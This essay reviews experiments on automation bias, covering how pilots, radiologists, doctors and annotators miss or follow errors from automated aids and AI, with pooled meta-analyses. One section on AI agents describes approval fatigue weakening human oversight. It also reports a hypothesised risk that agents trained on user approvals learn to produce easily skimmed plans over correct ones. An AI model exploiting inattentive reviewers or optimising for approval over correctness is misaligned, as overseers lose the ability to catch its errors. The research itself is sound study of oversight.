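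The participants in these experiments were not checking a machine, but someone reviewing an accurate machine is also looking for rare targets, the machine's errors, which become rarer as the machine improves. Rarity alone could lower the correction rate, even if the remaining errors are no harder to see. It could also lower the harmful override rate, because people who expect few targets report fewer that are not there.

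### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people monitor an automated system. Across two experiments, forty people took part in four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. In the main task, they steered to keep a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

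For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught seven of every eight malfunctions) or low (nine of every sixteen). For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine kept changing. The paper described this as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. People seem to check a machine less when it behaves steadily than when its behaviour varies.

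When monitoring the gauges was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Bainbridge, in which people cannot monitor. With no other task, participants could monitor for half an hour at a time, at least when failures were this frequent, but they monitored badly when they also had to steer and manage fuel, which is closer to how pilots work.

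### Omission and commission errors, with and without an aid

That experiment varied how the automation behaved but did not test whether people would have done better without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made this comparison with 80 students in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the details. Each student flew eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a point on the map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone.

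Half the students also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that it could miss events or give wrong advice, whereas the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students could detect every failure by looking at another part of the screen.

The table gives the average number of errors per student. The report does not list the unaided group's errors on the six events where the aid was wrong, but its totals imply there were almost none.

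| Events | Number | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 16.15 | 4.97 |
| Aid gave no instruction | 6 | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 0 | 3.92 |
| All | 100 | 16.32 | 11.33 |

On the six events the aid missed, students with the aid made about 13 times as many omission errors as students without it. Those with the aid followed its wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time. Only one student made no commission errors, and 23% made all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the disparity should raise concern about modern cockpit design.

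The aid reduced total errors by about 30%, although Skitka and her co-authors summarise the study by saying that people without the aid outperformed those with it. Their summary is true only of the events on which the aid failed, not of all 100 events together. The gap on the failure events may also be somewhat too wide, because any response to the six silent events counted as noticing, even a wrong one, and this scoring favours whoever responds more often.

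In the terms used earlier, this is clear augmentation and very little synergy. The aid would have made 12 errors if it had carried out its own instructions, and the students using it made 11.33. The difference is small because the students corrected 47% of the aid's failures by checking the gauges but got nearly 6% of the other events wrong even though its instructions were correct, so they removed only slightly more errors than they added.

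Too much trust in the aid does not readily explain these results. The students missed many of its failures even though they thought it failed more often than it did. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

### More automation, and the cost when it fails

Skitka's students did better in routine conditions and worse when the aid failed. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) found the same trade-off across 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked systems by how much of the work the automation does, from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people performed worse after a failure and were less aware of the situation.

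The harm seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing what to do. When a display highlights an unusual gauge, the operator must still work out a response, which keeps him somewhat aware of the situation. If the system recommends "close valve 3", he can skip that work. This boundary is tentative because it comes from comparing which results were statistically significant in a fairly small set of experiments with different tasks.

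Whether the aid is worth using depends on how often it fails and how much harm the resulting errors do. In Skitka's data, it lowered the error rate from about 18% to 6% on events where it worked, but raised it from about 1% to 53% on events where it failed. If these error rates held however often the aid failed, it would reduce total errors as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. If an error during a failure did ten times as much harm as a routine one, the aid would have to fail on fewer than about one event in 40 to reduce total harm.

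These rates would probably change with a more reliable aid, because its users might be less ready for a failure. The trade-off therefore doesn't imply that less automation is safer overall, but it does mean that testing only routine cases will make a highly automated system look better than it is.

### Inattention or sensible economy?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explained complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete for their limited attention, people move it away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. An omission error follows when they do not look at the gauge. They can make a commission error in the same way, by following the machine's instruction without checking the gauge. But they may also make one after looking at a gauge that contradicts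 the instruction, because they discount the reading or do not take it in.

An operator can open the right display without noticing what is on it, so a remedy that only logs which displays were opened cannot confirm that he noticed the information. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that automation bias persisted despite training and instructions, and affected teams as well as individuals.

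Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, objected in the early 2000s that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone responsible for several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even a perfect schedule of checks will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would check the machine and then show that the person checked it less often. Most experiments count missed failures without making this comparison.

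Checking a program's work less often can be rational. Suppose a clerk takes 10 seconds to check an entry, the check always reveals any error, and each error found saves an hour of later work. Checking every entry saves time overall if the program makes more than one error per 360 entries. If it makes one per 1,000, the clerk spends nearly three hours checking for each hour saved, and would do better to check only entries that look doubtful. When the entry is a drug dose that could kill a patient, checking every one can be worthwhile however reliable the program is.

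Moray's reply is correct about what counts as proof, and it fits the finding that people monitor well when they have no other task. It explains the behavior of Skitka's students less well. They thought the aid missed nearly one event in five, which was a reason to keep checking the gauges. The attention they saved also did not visibly improve their steering, which was no better than that of students without the aid. They may still have been sensible in a weaker sense, since checking takes effort and missing an event in a course exercise has no consequences for the student.

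The objection also changes what to ask of employers. Checking a reliable machine less often may be a sensible way for a worker to manage his workload, but still be wrong for the patient or passenger who is harmed when he misses an error. Telling him to be more vigilant does not change his reasons for checking less, but giving him fewer competing tasks might.

### From students to operators

The participants in Skitka's study were undergraduates earning course credit, and they had two five-minute practice trials. Professional operators know their equipment, and their lives or careers may depend on it, so they could be better monitors than the students. However, the results from radiologists and from Parasuraman and Manzey's review give little reason to expect expertise to remove the problem.

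The failure rates in these experiments are less realistic than the participants. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, or once every five and a half minutes. Even the more reliable routine in the complacency experiments missed one malfunction in eight. An autopilot or an infusion pump that failed so often would not be sold. The rare-target results suggest that people would miss a larger share of failures if failures came once a year, but an experiment of an hour or two cannot measure that share. The total number missed could still be far lower because there would be so few failures.

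These experiments also don't test Bainbridge's point about skill, because the sessions were too short for skills to fade and the students had no long-practised skill to lose. The experiments are good evidence that automation changes where people direct their attention, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens to an operator's competence over years.

### AI agents and the approval prompt

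In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents recreate the conditions Bainbridge described. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running code. Their position paper draws on earlier research to support a recommendation and reports no new experiment.

Developers commonly design agents to ask the user's permission at certain steps. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who see repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users are also trying to get their own work done, and agents produce plans, reasoning and file changes faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers coped by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would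 do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The laboratory evidence supports part of this. Participants who had to steer while monitoring missed failures that people with a single task caught, and a user with their own task to finish is in the same position. Approval requests come often, unlike the signals on Mackworth's dial, but if the agent is good, harmful ones are rare, so the luggage and mammogram searches are probably a closer comparison.

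Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that overseeing agents degrades the abilities that oversight requires. This claim rests largely on users' own reports and on research into uses of AI other than agents, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour easily skimmed plans over correct ones. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

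Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow a plan while the agent carries it out. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that users cannot adapt, for instance by giving an agent less access or reviewing its finished work in one batch, which Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend.

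They also suggest inserting known errors into an agent's output and counting how many the user catches. This would measure the correction rate directly, in the user's own work and over months instead of minutes. Bainbridge considered a similar idea for plant operators but warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often, because the operators would stop trusting it.

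## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

Planting errors in an AI's output shows how people respond to bad advice, but not how much they gain from good advice. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured both by giving doctors the real output of two language models, including its mistakes. Four radiologists read the written MRI reports of 200 patients and sorted the plaques (fatty deposits) in the two main neck arteries into six categories. Type VI, in which the plaque has bled internally or its surface has broken, is the most worrying because it raises the risk of stroke.

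Without AI, the two junior radiologists agreed with an expert panel's classification in 61.75% of their 800 readings. With DeepSeek-R1, the larger of the two models, their agreement rose to 87.75%. Their most common error without AI, putting a type VI plaque in the less serious category IV–V, fell from 88 readings to 21. The two senior radiologists' agreement rose from 77% to 92.25%.

However, 33 of the juniors' 800 readings were right without AI and wrong with it. If all 33 belong to the readings with DeepSeek-R1, about 241 readings went from wrong to right, or about seven for each one that went from right to wrong. The new errors occurred mostly at the boundaries between categories, where the report was ambiguous. In 12 of the 33, the doctor rated a type IV–V plaque as type VI, and in four the doctor made the opposite error, so more of these errors were on the side of caution.

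This is augmentation, and the seniors may have achieved synergy too. DeepSeek-R1 alone agreed with the experts on 87.41% of arteries. With its help, the juniors did about as well as the model and the seniors did better. But the model's score covers all 433 patients in the study, whereas the radiologists read a sample chosen to include more of the rare categories.

The gain is probably smaller than it looks. The radiologists always worked without AI first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They read reports instead of images, and experts set the correct answers from the same text, which suits a language model. Some of the 33 losses and some of the gains may also be due to chance, since a doctor who reads the same report twice will not always classify it the same way. The larger model also took time to answer, and the average reading time rose from 36 seconds to 60.

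### Advice that researchers made wrong

Thirty-three harmful changes are too few to show much about who gives in to bad advice, so other researchers have produced bad advice deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine the next step in a patient's care. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the product credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

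| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the correction rate, and even the best group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the experiment, the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. Dratsch was surprised that the suggestions affected these radiologists at all.

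If the rates in the table apply to the 40 later mammograms, an inexperienced radiologist would correct two or three of the 12 wrong suggestions but replace nearly six of the 28 right ones with wrong ratings. That leaves about 15 wrong ratings, three more than if the radiologist had accepted every suggestion. A very experienced radiologist would end up with between 11 and 12, about the same as by accepting every suggestion. We can't tell from the experiment whether the radiologists would have done better alone, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. Wrong ratings also include categories that are too high, so a wrong rating isn't necessarily a missed cancer.

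Experience gave readers more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the study mentioned earlier in which an AI wrongly marked harmless blood vessels. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these cases unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% with them. The drop was smaller among moderately experienced readers, from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings. A plausible reason for the difference from the mammogram experiment is that an expert can recognise a harmless vessel, whereas choosing between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement.

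Both experiments concern commission errors. The best evidence on omission errors comes from an experiment that tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's trade-press account, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also spent less time looking at these cases when the AI had not flagged the cancer.

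The readers found most of these cancers unaided, and the scans were the same in both conditions, so the 32-point drop seems to come from seeing the AI's output. This helps to explain why a person's check so often fails when the machine's does. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the study had ten readers and the researchers had filled the set of scans with AI errors.

Training in AI does not stop wrong advice from misleading doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unmodified recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors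 in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The gap was similar for the leading diagnosis alone (90.5% against 76.1%).

These averages understate the effect of a flawed recommendation, because half the cases in the second group contained no planted error. If the whole gap in leading diagnoses came from the cases with errors, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower. The averages also include doctors who did not look at the recommendations. About 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, but the course did not prevent flawed recommendations from lowering accuracy.

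The problem also seems to occur with human advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. Doctors who follow a wrong suggestion may simply be relying on advice because they are unsure, as people often do.

Explanations might help, because they give the person something to check. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely remotely monitored patients were to need urgent care. Each participant rated their concern about ten patients from 0 to 10. The screen showed an AI prediction as a red bar, highlighted relevant vital signs and test results, did both, or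 did neither.

Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, but when the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. The measure must be able to go below zero, presumably because participants could worry more about stable patients than about those in danger. The highlighted data made little difference even when they contradicted the prediction. Rayo said that the red bar "swept everything else away". Participants' screens showed the prediction alongside the information they needed to overrule it.

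### An AI that gets steadily worse

In these experiments, right and wrong suggestions were mixed together. An AI can also deteriorate while in use, for instance when its inputs become faulty, and the doctor is supposed to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors do notice in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 experienced doctors, though the paper describes them all as physicians. Nearly half reported no professional experience.

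Participants listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw each displayed as a graph on a laptop, and classified it as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the graph also showed a different recording from the one being played, as an extra sign of malfunction.

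Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave their own answer and a confidence rating, and then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This procedure is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they rely on a machine. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people override bad recommendations. They could also use the initial answers to measure how well people did alone.

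Participants were right 81% of the time in the first block, when the AI was right 90% of the time, and 58% of the time in the last block. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants were less accurate than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it.

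The 58% is also the rate at which participants corrected the AI, because every recommendation in that block was wrong. It is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. A participant who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer each time.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly whether the system had changed. Participants' average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues describe a procedure that gave no feedback after each answer, so participants could detect the decline only by disagreeing with the AI more often and concluding that the AI was at fault.

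Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, the participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The two groups' results diverged significantly over the four blocks, in the opposite direction from the prediction. The gap in the last block is less than two standard errors, with 24 people in each group, so it is too weak to show that forcing does harm. But the participants who answered first had often worked out the right answer and then given it up, which the procedure was meant to prevent.

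Their confidence ratings suggest a reason. Across the four blocks, their unaided accuracy did not decline, but their confidence in their unaided answers did, and sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively propose that someone who has been told an AI is 96% accurate, and who keeps disagreeing with it, may well decide that their own hearing is the problem. If so, asking people to commit to an answer first does not help much unless they also have a reason to trust that answer.

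Schlicker and colleagues could not separate the effect of the mismatched graphs in the last block from that of the wrong recommendations. The mismatch alone is unlikely to explain the results, though, because the unaided answers were based on the same mismatched material and were no less accurate than before.

An AI that goes from 90% to 0% over 40 recordings is an extreme case. Real malfunctions may be subtler and so harder to notice. But a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and check other signs before accepting that a heart sounds normal. Doctors with more experience did not do detectably better in the experiment, but a group of 11 is too small to rule out a difference.

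### Fewer corrections with the same score

People can become much worse at correcting an AI without any visible change in overall accuracy, so a hospital that would presumably investigate a drop in accuracy to 58% might not notice the problem. In Shi and colleagues' experiment on overseeing AI, groups who saw Sonnet's candidate answers corrected 20.6% of its errors instead of 36.7%.

The reported percentages can be turned into counts per 1,000 questions, starting from what Sonnet got right by itself.

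| Per 1,000 questions | People alone | People with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 653 |
| Add: Sonnet wrong, people right | 127 | 71 |
| Subtract: Sonnet right, people wrong | 155 | 107 |
| People right | 625 | 617 |

With the candidate answers, people lost 56 right answers on questions where Sonnet was wrong and gained 48 on questions where it was right. These changes nearly cancel out, but the 56 lost answers make up over two-fifths of the cases in which people could have corrected Sonnet.

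Shi and colleagues had tried to avoid this result by showing the three candidates in random order and hiding how confident the model was, so that people would not simply take its favourite. But when Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list found the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deceptive AI and 16% on a set about values. Picking at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. Since nothing marked the favourite, either people were inclined to make the same mistake as Sonnet, or its reasons for the wrong answer were more convincing than those for the right one.

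A second form of assistance, using Google's Gemini, divided each question into parts. Gemini was supposed to fill in the parts it was confident about and leave the rest to the person. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. People were supposed to contribute what Gemini lacked, but they mostly reviewed what it had written. Here too, on questions Gemini got wrong, people were right less often with its help (21.8%) than without it (36.2%). But they made errors much less often on questions Gemini got right, and overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, slightly above Gemini's own score.

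Even with a lower correction rate, the second method was worth using if the group's answer is final and all errors count equally. It was less useful if the people were there to catch what the model missed. Groups judging detailed plans by AI agents recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's divided questions. The help made groups better at recognising safe plans, but approving an unsafe plan is usually the more serious mistake.

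The averages also combine very different results across tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26 points on factual questions. For the factual questions, the benchmark scores came from models with access to web search, which the assistants lacked.

Throughout the analysis, Shi and colleagues counted the AI as wrong on a question if the model's separate benchmark answer was wrong, but the advice on the person's screen may have been different. The 20.6% is therefore only an approximate correction rate. The comparison was also observational. A sample of 3,957 questions and 35,613 judgements makes chance an unlikely explanation for a 16-point drop, but it does not remove either problem.

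### Good advice ignored

People also reject advice that would have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose complex written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by an estimated two percentage points, with a confidence interval from four points worse to eight points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

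Most of the model's advantage therefore disappeared when a doctor used it. Goh and colleagues suggested several reasons but did not test them. The doctors may have asked GPT-4 less useful questions than the researchers did, or stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a better model would not help a doctor who dismisses its correct suggestions.

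*Augmentation or erosion?* hypothesises that advice helps in some tasks and not in others because some advice is easier to check. When an AI marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can check it by looking. When it proposes a diagnosis for a complicated case, checking the proposal takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis, so a doctor who could not have reached the right answer alone may not recognise it. The carotid study is compatible with this hypothesis. Wang and colleagues instructed the models to match the wording of each report to features of the plaque and then apply published criteria, which gave the radiologists steps they could check against the report. No experiment described here varied how easy the advice was to check while keeping its accuracy the same, so the hypothesis remains untested.

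In 2023, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues examined more directly how experts weigh an AI's advice against their own view. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The clinical history improved their assessments on average, but the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions helped when the AI was confident but made the radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain.

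Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both judgements drew on the same image. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI predicts it from the same shadow, their agreement should add little confidence. A radiologist can make both errors by dismissing the AI when it disagrees and taking too much reassurance when it agrees. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, cases should usually go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist using the AI.

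Under-reliance also appears in the experiments on automation bias. In the first block of Schlicker's experiment, the AI made one error in ten and participants made nearly two. They must have rejected about a tenth of its right recommendations if they never corrected its error, and about a fifth if they always did. Dratsch's radiologists gave the wrong rating to around a fifth of the mammograms for which the AI suggested the right one. The same people followed bad advice and rejected good advice within an hour or so. This would be expected if they often could not tell which advice was good, and is hard to explain as too much or too little trust in the AI.

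General warnings are therefore unlikely to help, because telling such people to trust the AI more or less does not make them better at choosing when to override it.

### Effort and attitude

People do not always correct the errors they recognise. In 2025, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI's suggestions in an annotation task, the kind of labelling that produces training data. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong. They engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than the other participants.

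The requirement seems reasonable because the employer needs the corrections, but it makes rejecting a suggestion more work than accepting it. A participant who is unsure or tired therefore has a reason to accept. The clerk in the previous section, who weighs the time spent on a check against the errors it finds, would respond the same way. Many review systems also make rejection more work. For example, a doctor can often accept an AI's draft with one click but has to write a replacement to reject it.

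Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. Those who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues could not assign participants' attitudes as they could the version of the task, so sceptics may have done better for another reason, such as working more carefully. Their advantage could also shrink with a more accurate AI, because there would be fewer errors to find and more right suggestions to reject by mistake.

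### Planted errors and ordinary ones

For experiments that report how people did on both the AI's right and wrong answers, the last column of the table estimates the AI error rate above which these reviewers would remove more errors than they add. The estimates use the joint-error formula from earlier. The cockpit figures come from the students in Skitka's study, described in the previous section.

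| Reviewers | AI wrong in experiment | People right when AI wrong | People wrong when AI right | Review pays if AI error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a cockpit aid | 12% | 47% | 6% | 11% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's candidates | 35% | 21% | 16% | 44% |
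| Shi and colleagues, Gemini's divided questions | 37% | 22% | 11% | 33% |

There are good reasons not to assume that these rates carry over to practice. Dratsch's radiologists had to choose the exact category on a fine scale, which produces many disagreements that would not change a patient's care. Shi and colleagues chose sets of questions on which an AI scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model would have left people nothing to add. Nobody's health depended on the answers in any of these experiments. If the rates did carry over, human review would make most commercial products worse, since a hospital would be unlikely to buy a program that was wrong in 28% of cases.

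Researchers who plant errors have to use many of them to get enough data from each participant. Half of the recommendations in Schlicker's experiment were wrong, and the second group in the Pakistani trial got wrong recommendations for half of its cases. Such experiments can estimate how often people follow a wrong recommendation when they get one, but not how much harm this does in ordinary use, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

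The Pakistani trial illustrates the difference. If a flawed recommendation lowers the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 29 points, and half of the recommendations are flawed, the average loss is over 14 points. If one in 20 is flawed, the average loss is about 1.5 points, and good advice in the other 19 cases might well make up for that loss. The trial cannot show whether it would, because both groups could consult ChatGPT.

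The correction rate may also be lower in ordinary use, where AI errors are rarer, if people miss errors more often when they are rare, as they do with targets in luggage scans and mammograms.

Experiments that use an AI's own mistakes avoid part of this problem. In Wang's study, radiologists gained a great deal from models that were wrong on roughly one artery in six or eight. In Goh's, doctors gained little or nothing from a model that outscored them, and in Agarwal's, radiologists did no better on average with an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The doctors in all three experiments knew they were taking part in a study, and none of their answers decided a patient's treatment.

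## Pooled results, and attempts to make human review work better

The experiments described so far had mixed results. A language model helped radiologists a great deal in classifying neck arteries, but GPT-4 helped doctors little with hard diagnoses. A meta-analysis pools many experiments, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones, and can sometimes show how the experiments where AI helped differ from those where it hurt.

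*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, so the results can be used to measure both augmentation and synergy. Many experiments had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

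On average, AI augmented human performance, with people using AI outperforming people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), or 6.4 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. But there was no synergy on average, as people with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39) below the better of people alone and AI alone.

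The number of errors avoided at a g of 0.64 depends on how much people's scores vary. It might be one in 100 cases among experts who all score within a few points of each other, and ten in 100 among students of very mixed ability.

### Who was better to begin with

The average of −0.23 combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

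Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with another team's experiment, which kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people working alone did only slightly better than a coin toss. When they worked with the AI, they changed four more answers per 100 from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On the birds, they corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they made wrong. The AI made only 27 errors per 100, so people must have corrected at least 63% of them. The AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, so the difference comes from how much people could improve on its answers.

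Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. How most systems divide authority may also matter. In more than 95% of them, the person made the final decision, even when the AI was better at the task.

The overall average therefore depends on which AI systems researchers tested. An average of −0.23 is roughly what one would expect if people were stronger than the AI in about 30% of the comparisons. Experiments with stronger AI would probably produce a lower average even if people handled its advice in the same way.

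This does not mean an organisation should simply use whichever is better alone, because it would first have to find out which one that is on its own cases. The meta-analysis also sets its baseline slightly too high, because it picks the better performer after the results are in, and some of that performer's lead may be good luck. Luck is unlikely to account for a shortfall as large as 0.54.

The kind of task also mattered. The combination did worse by 0.27 on decisions among fixed options. It did better by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but with only 34 comparisons the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. About 85% of all the comparisons involved decisions, as do most of the reviewing jobs considered here.

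### The same pattern with newer AI

Most of these experiments used AI that classified or predicted, and the search ended about seven months after the release of ChatGPT. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that the studies from 2022–23, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction. This could have suggested that the shortfall was disappearing.

Later evidence does not support that reading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons included a score for AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) below the better of person or AI alone. Leaving out eight outliers among the 54 experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

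The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence. They are less clear evidence about error itself, because the newer experiments also measured speed and creative quality. The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a second statistical test did not detect missing studies. Peer review also takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced.

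AI agents searched for papers, selected them and copied their figures for the update, so the update is itself an example of people checking a machine. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of three stages, and an agent built on another company's model checked 30 more at each. That agent agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include, and the disagreements were over papers whose text it could not open. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked for them, but with a sample that small, up to about one paper in ten could still contain an error. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that models from different companies may make similar errors.

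### How common automation bias is, and what raises it

Reviews of automation bias try to establish how often people follow wrong advice, which pooled scores do not show. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research from several fields in *Automation bias*, focusing on software that advises clinicians. They noted that most studies found better overall performance with such software, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

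Estimates of how often clinicians follow wrong automated advice vary widely. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. *Black Box Warning*, on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The figures are hard to compare because the 6% seems to be a share of all cases, not just those the system got wrong. If the system was wrong in 12% of cases, for instance, then 6% of all cases would be half of its errors.

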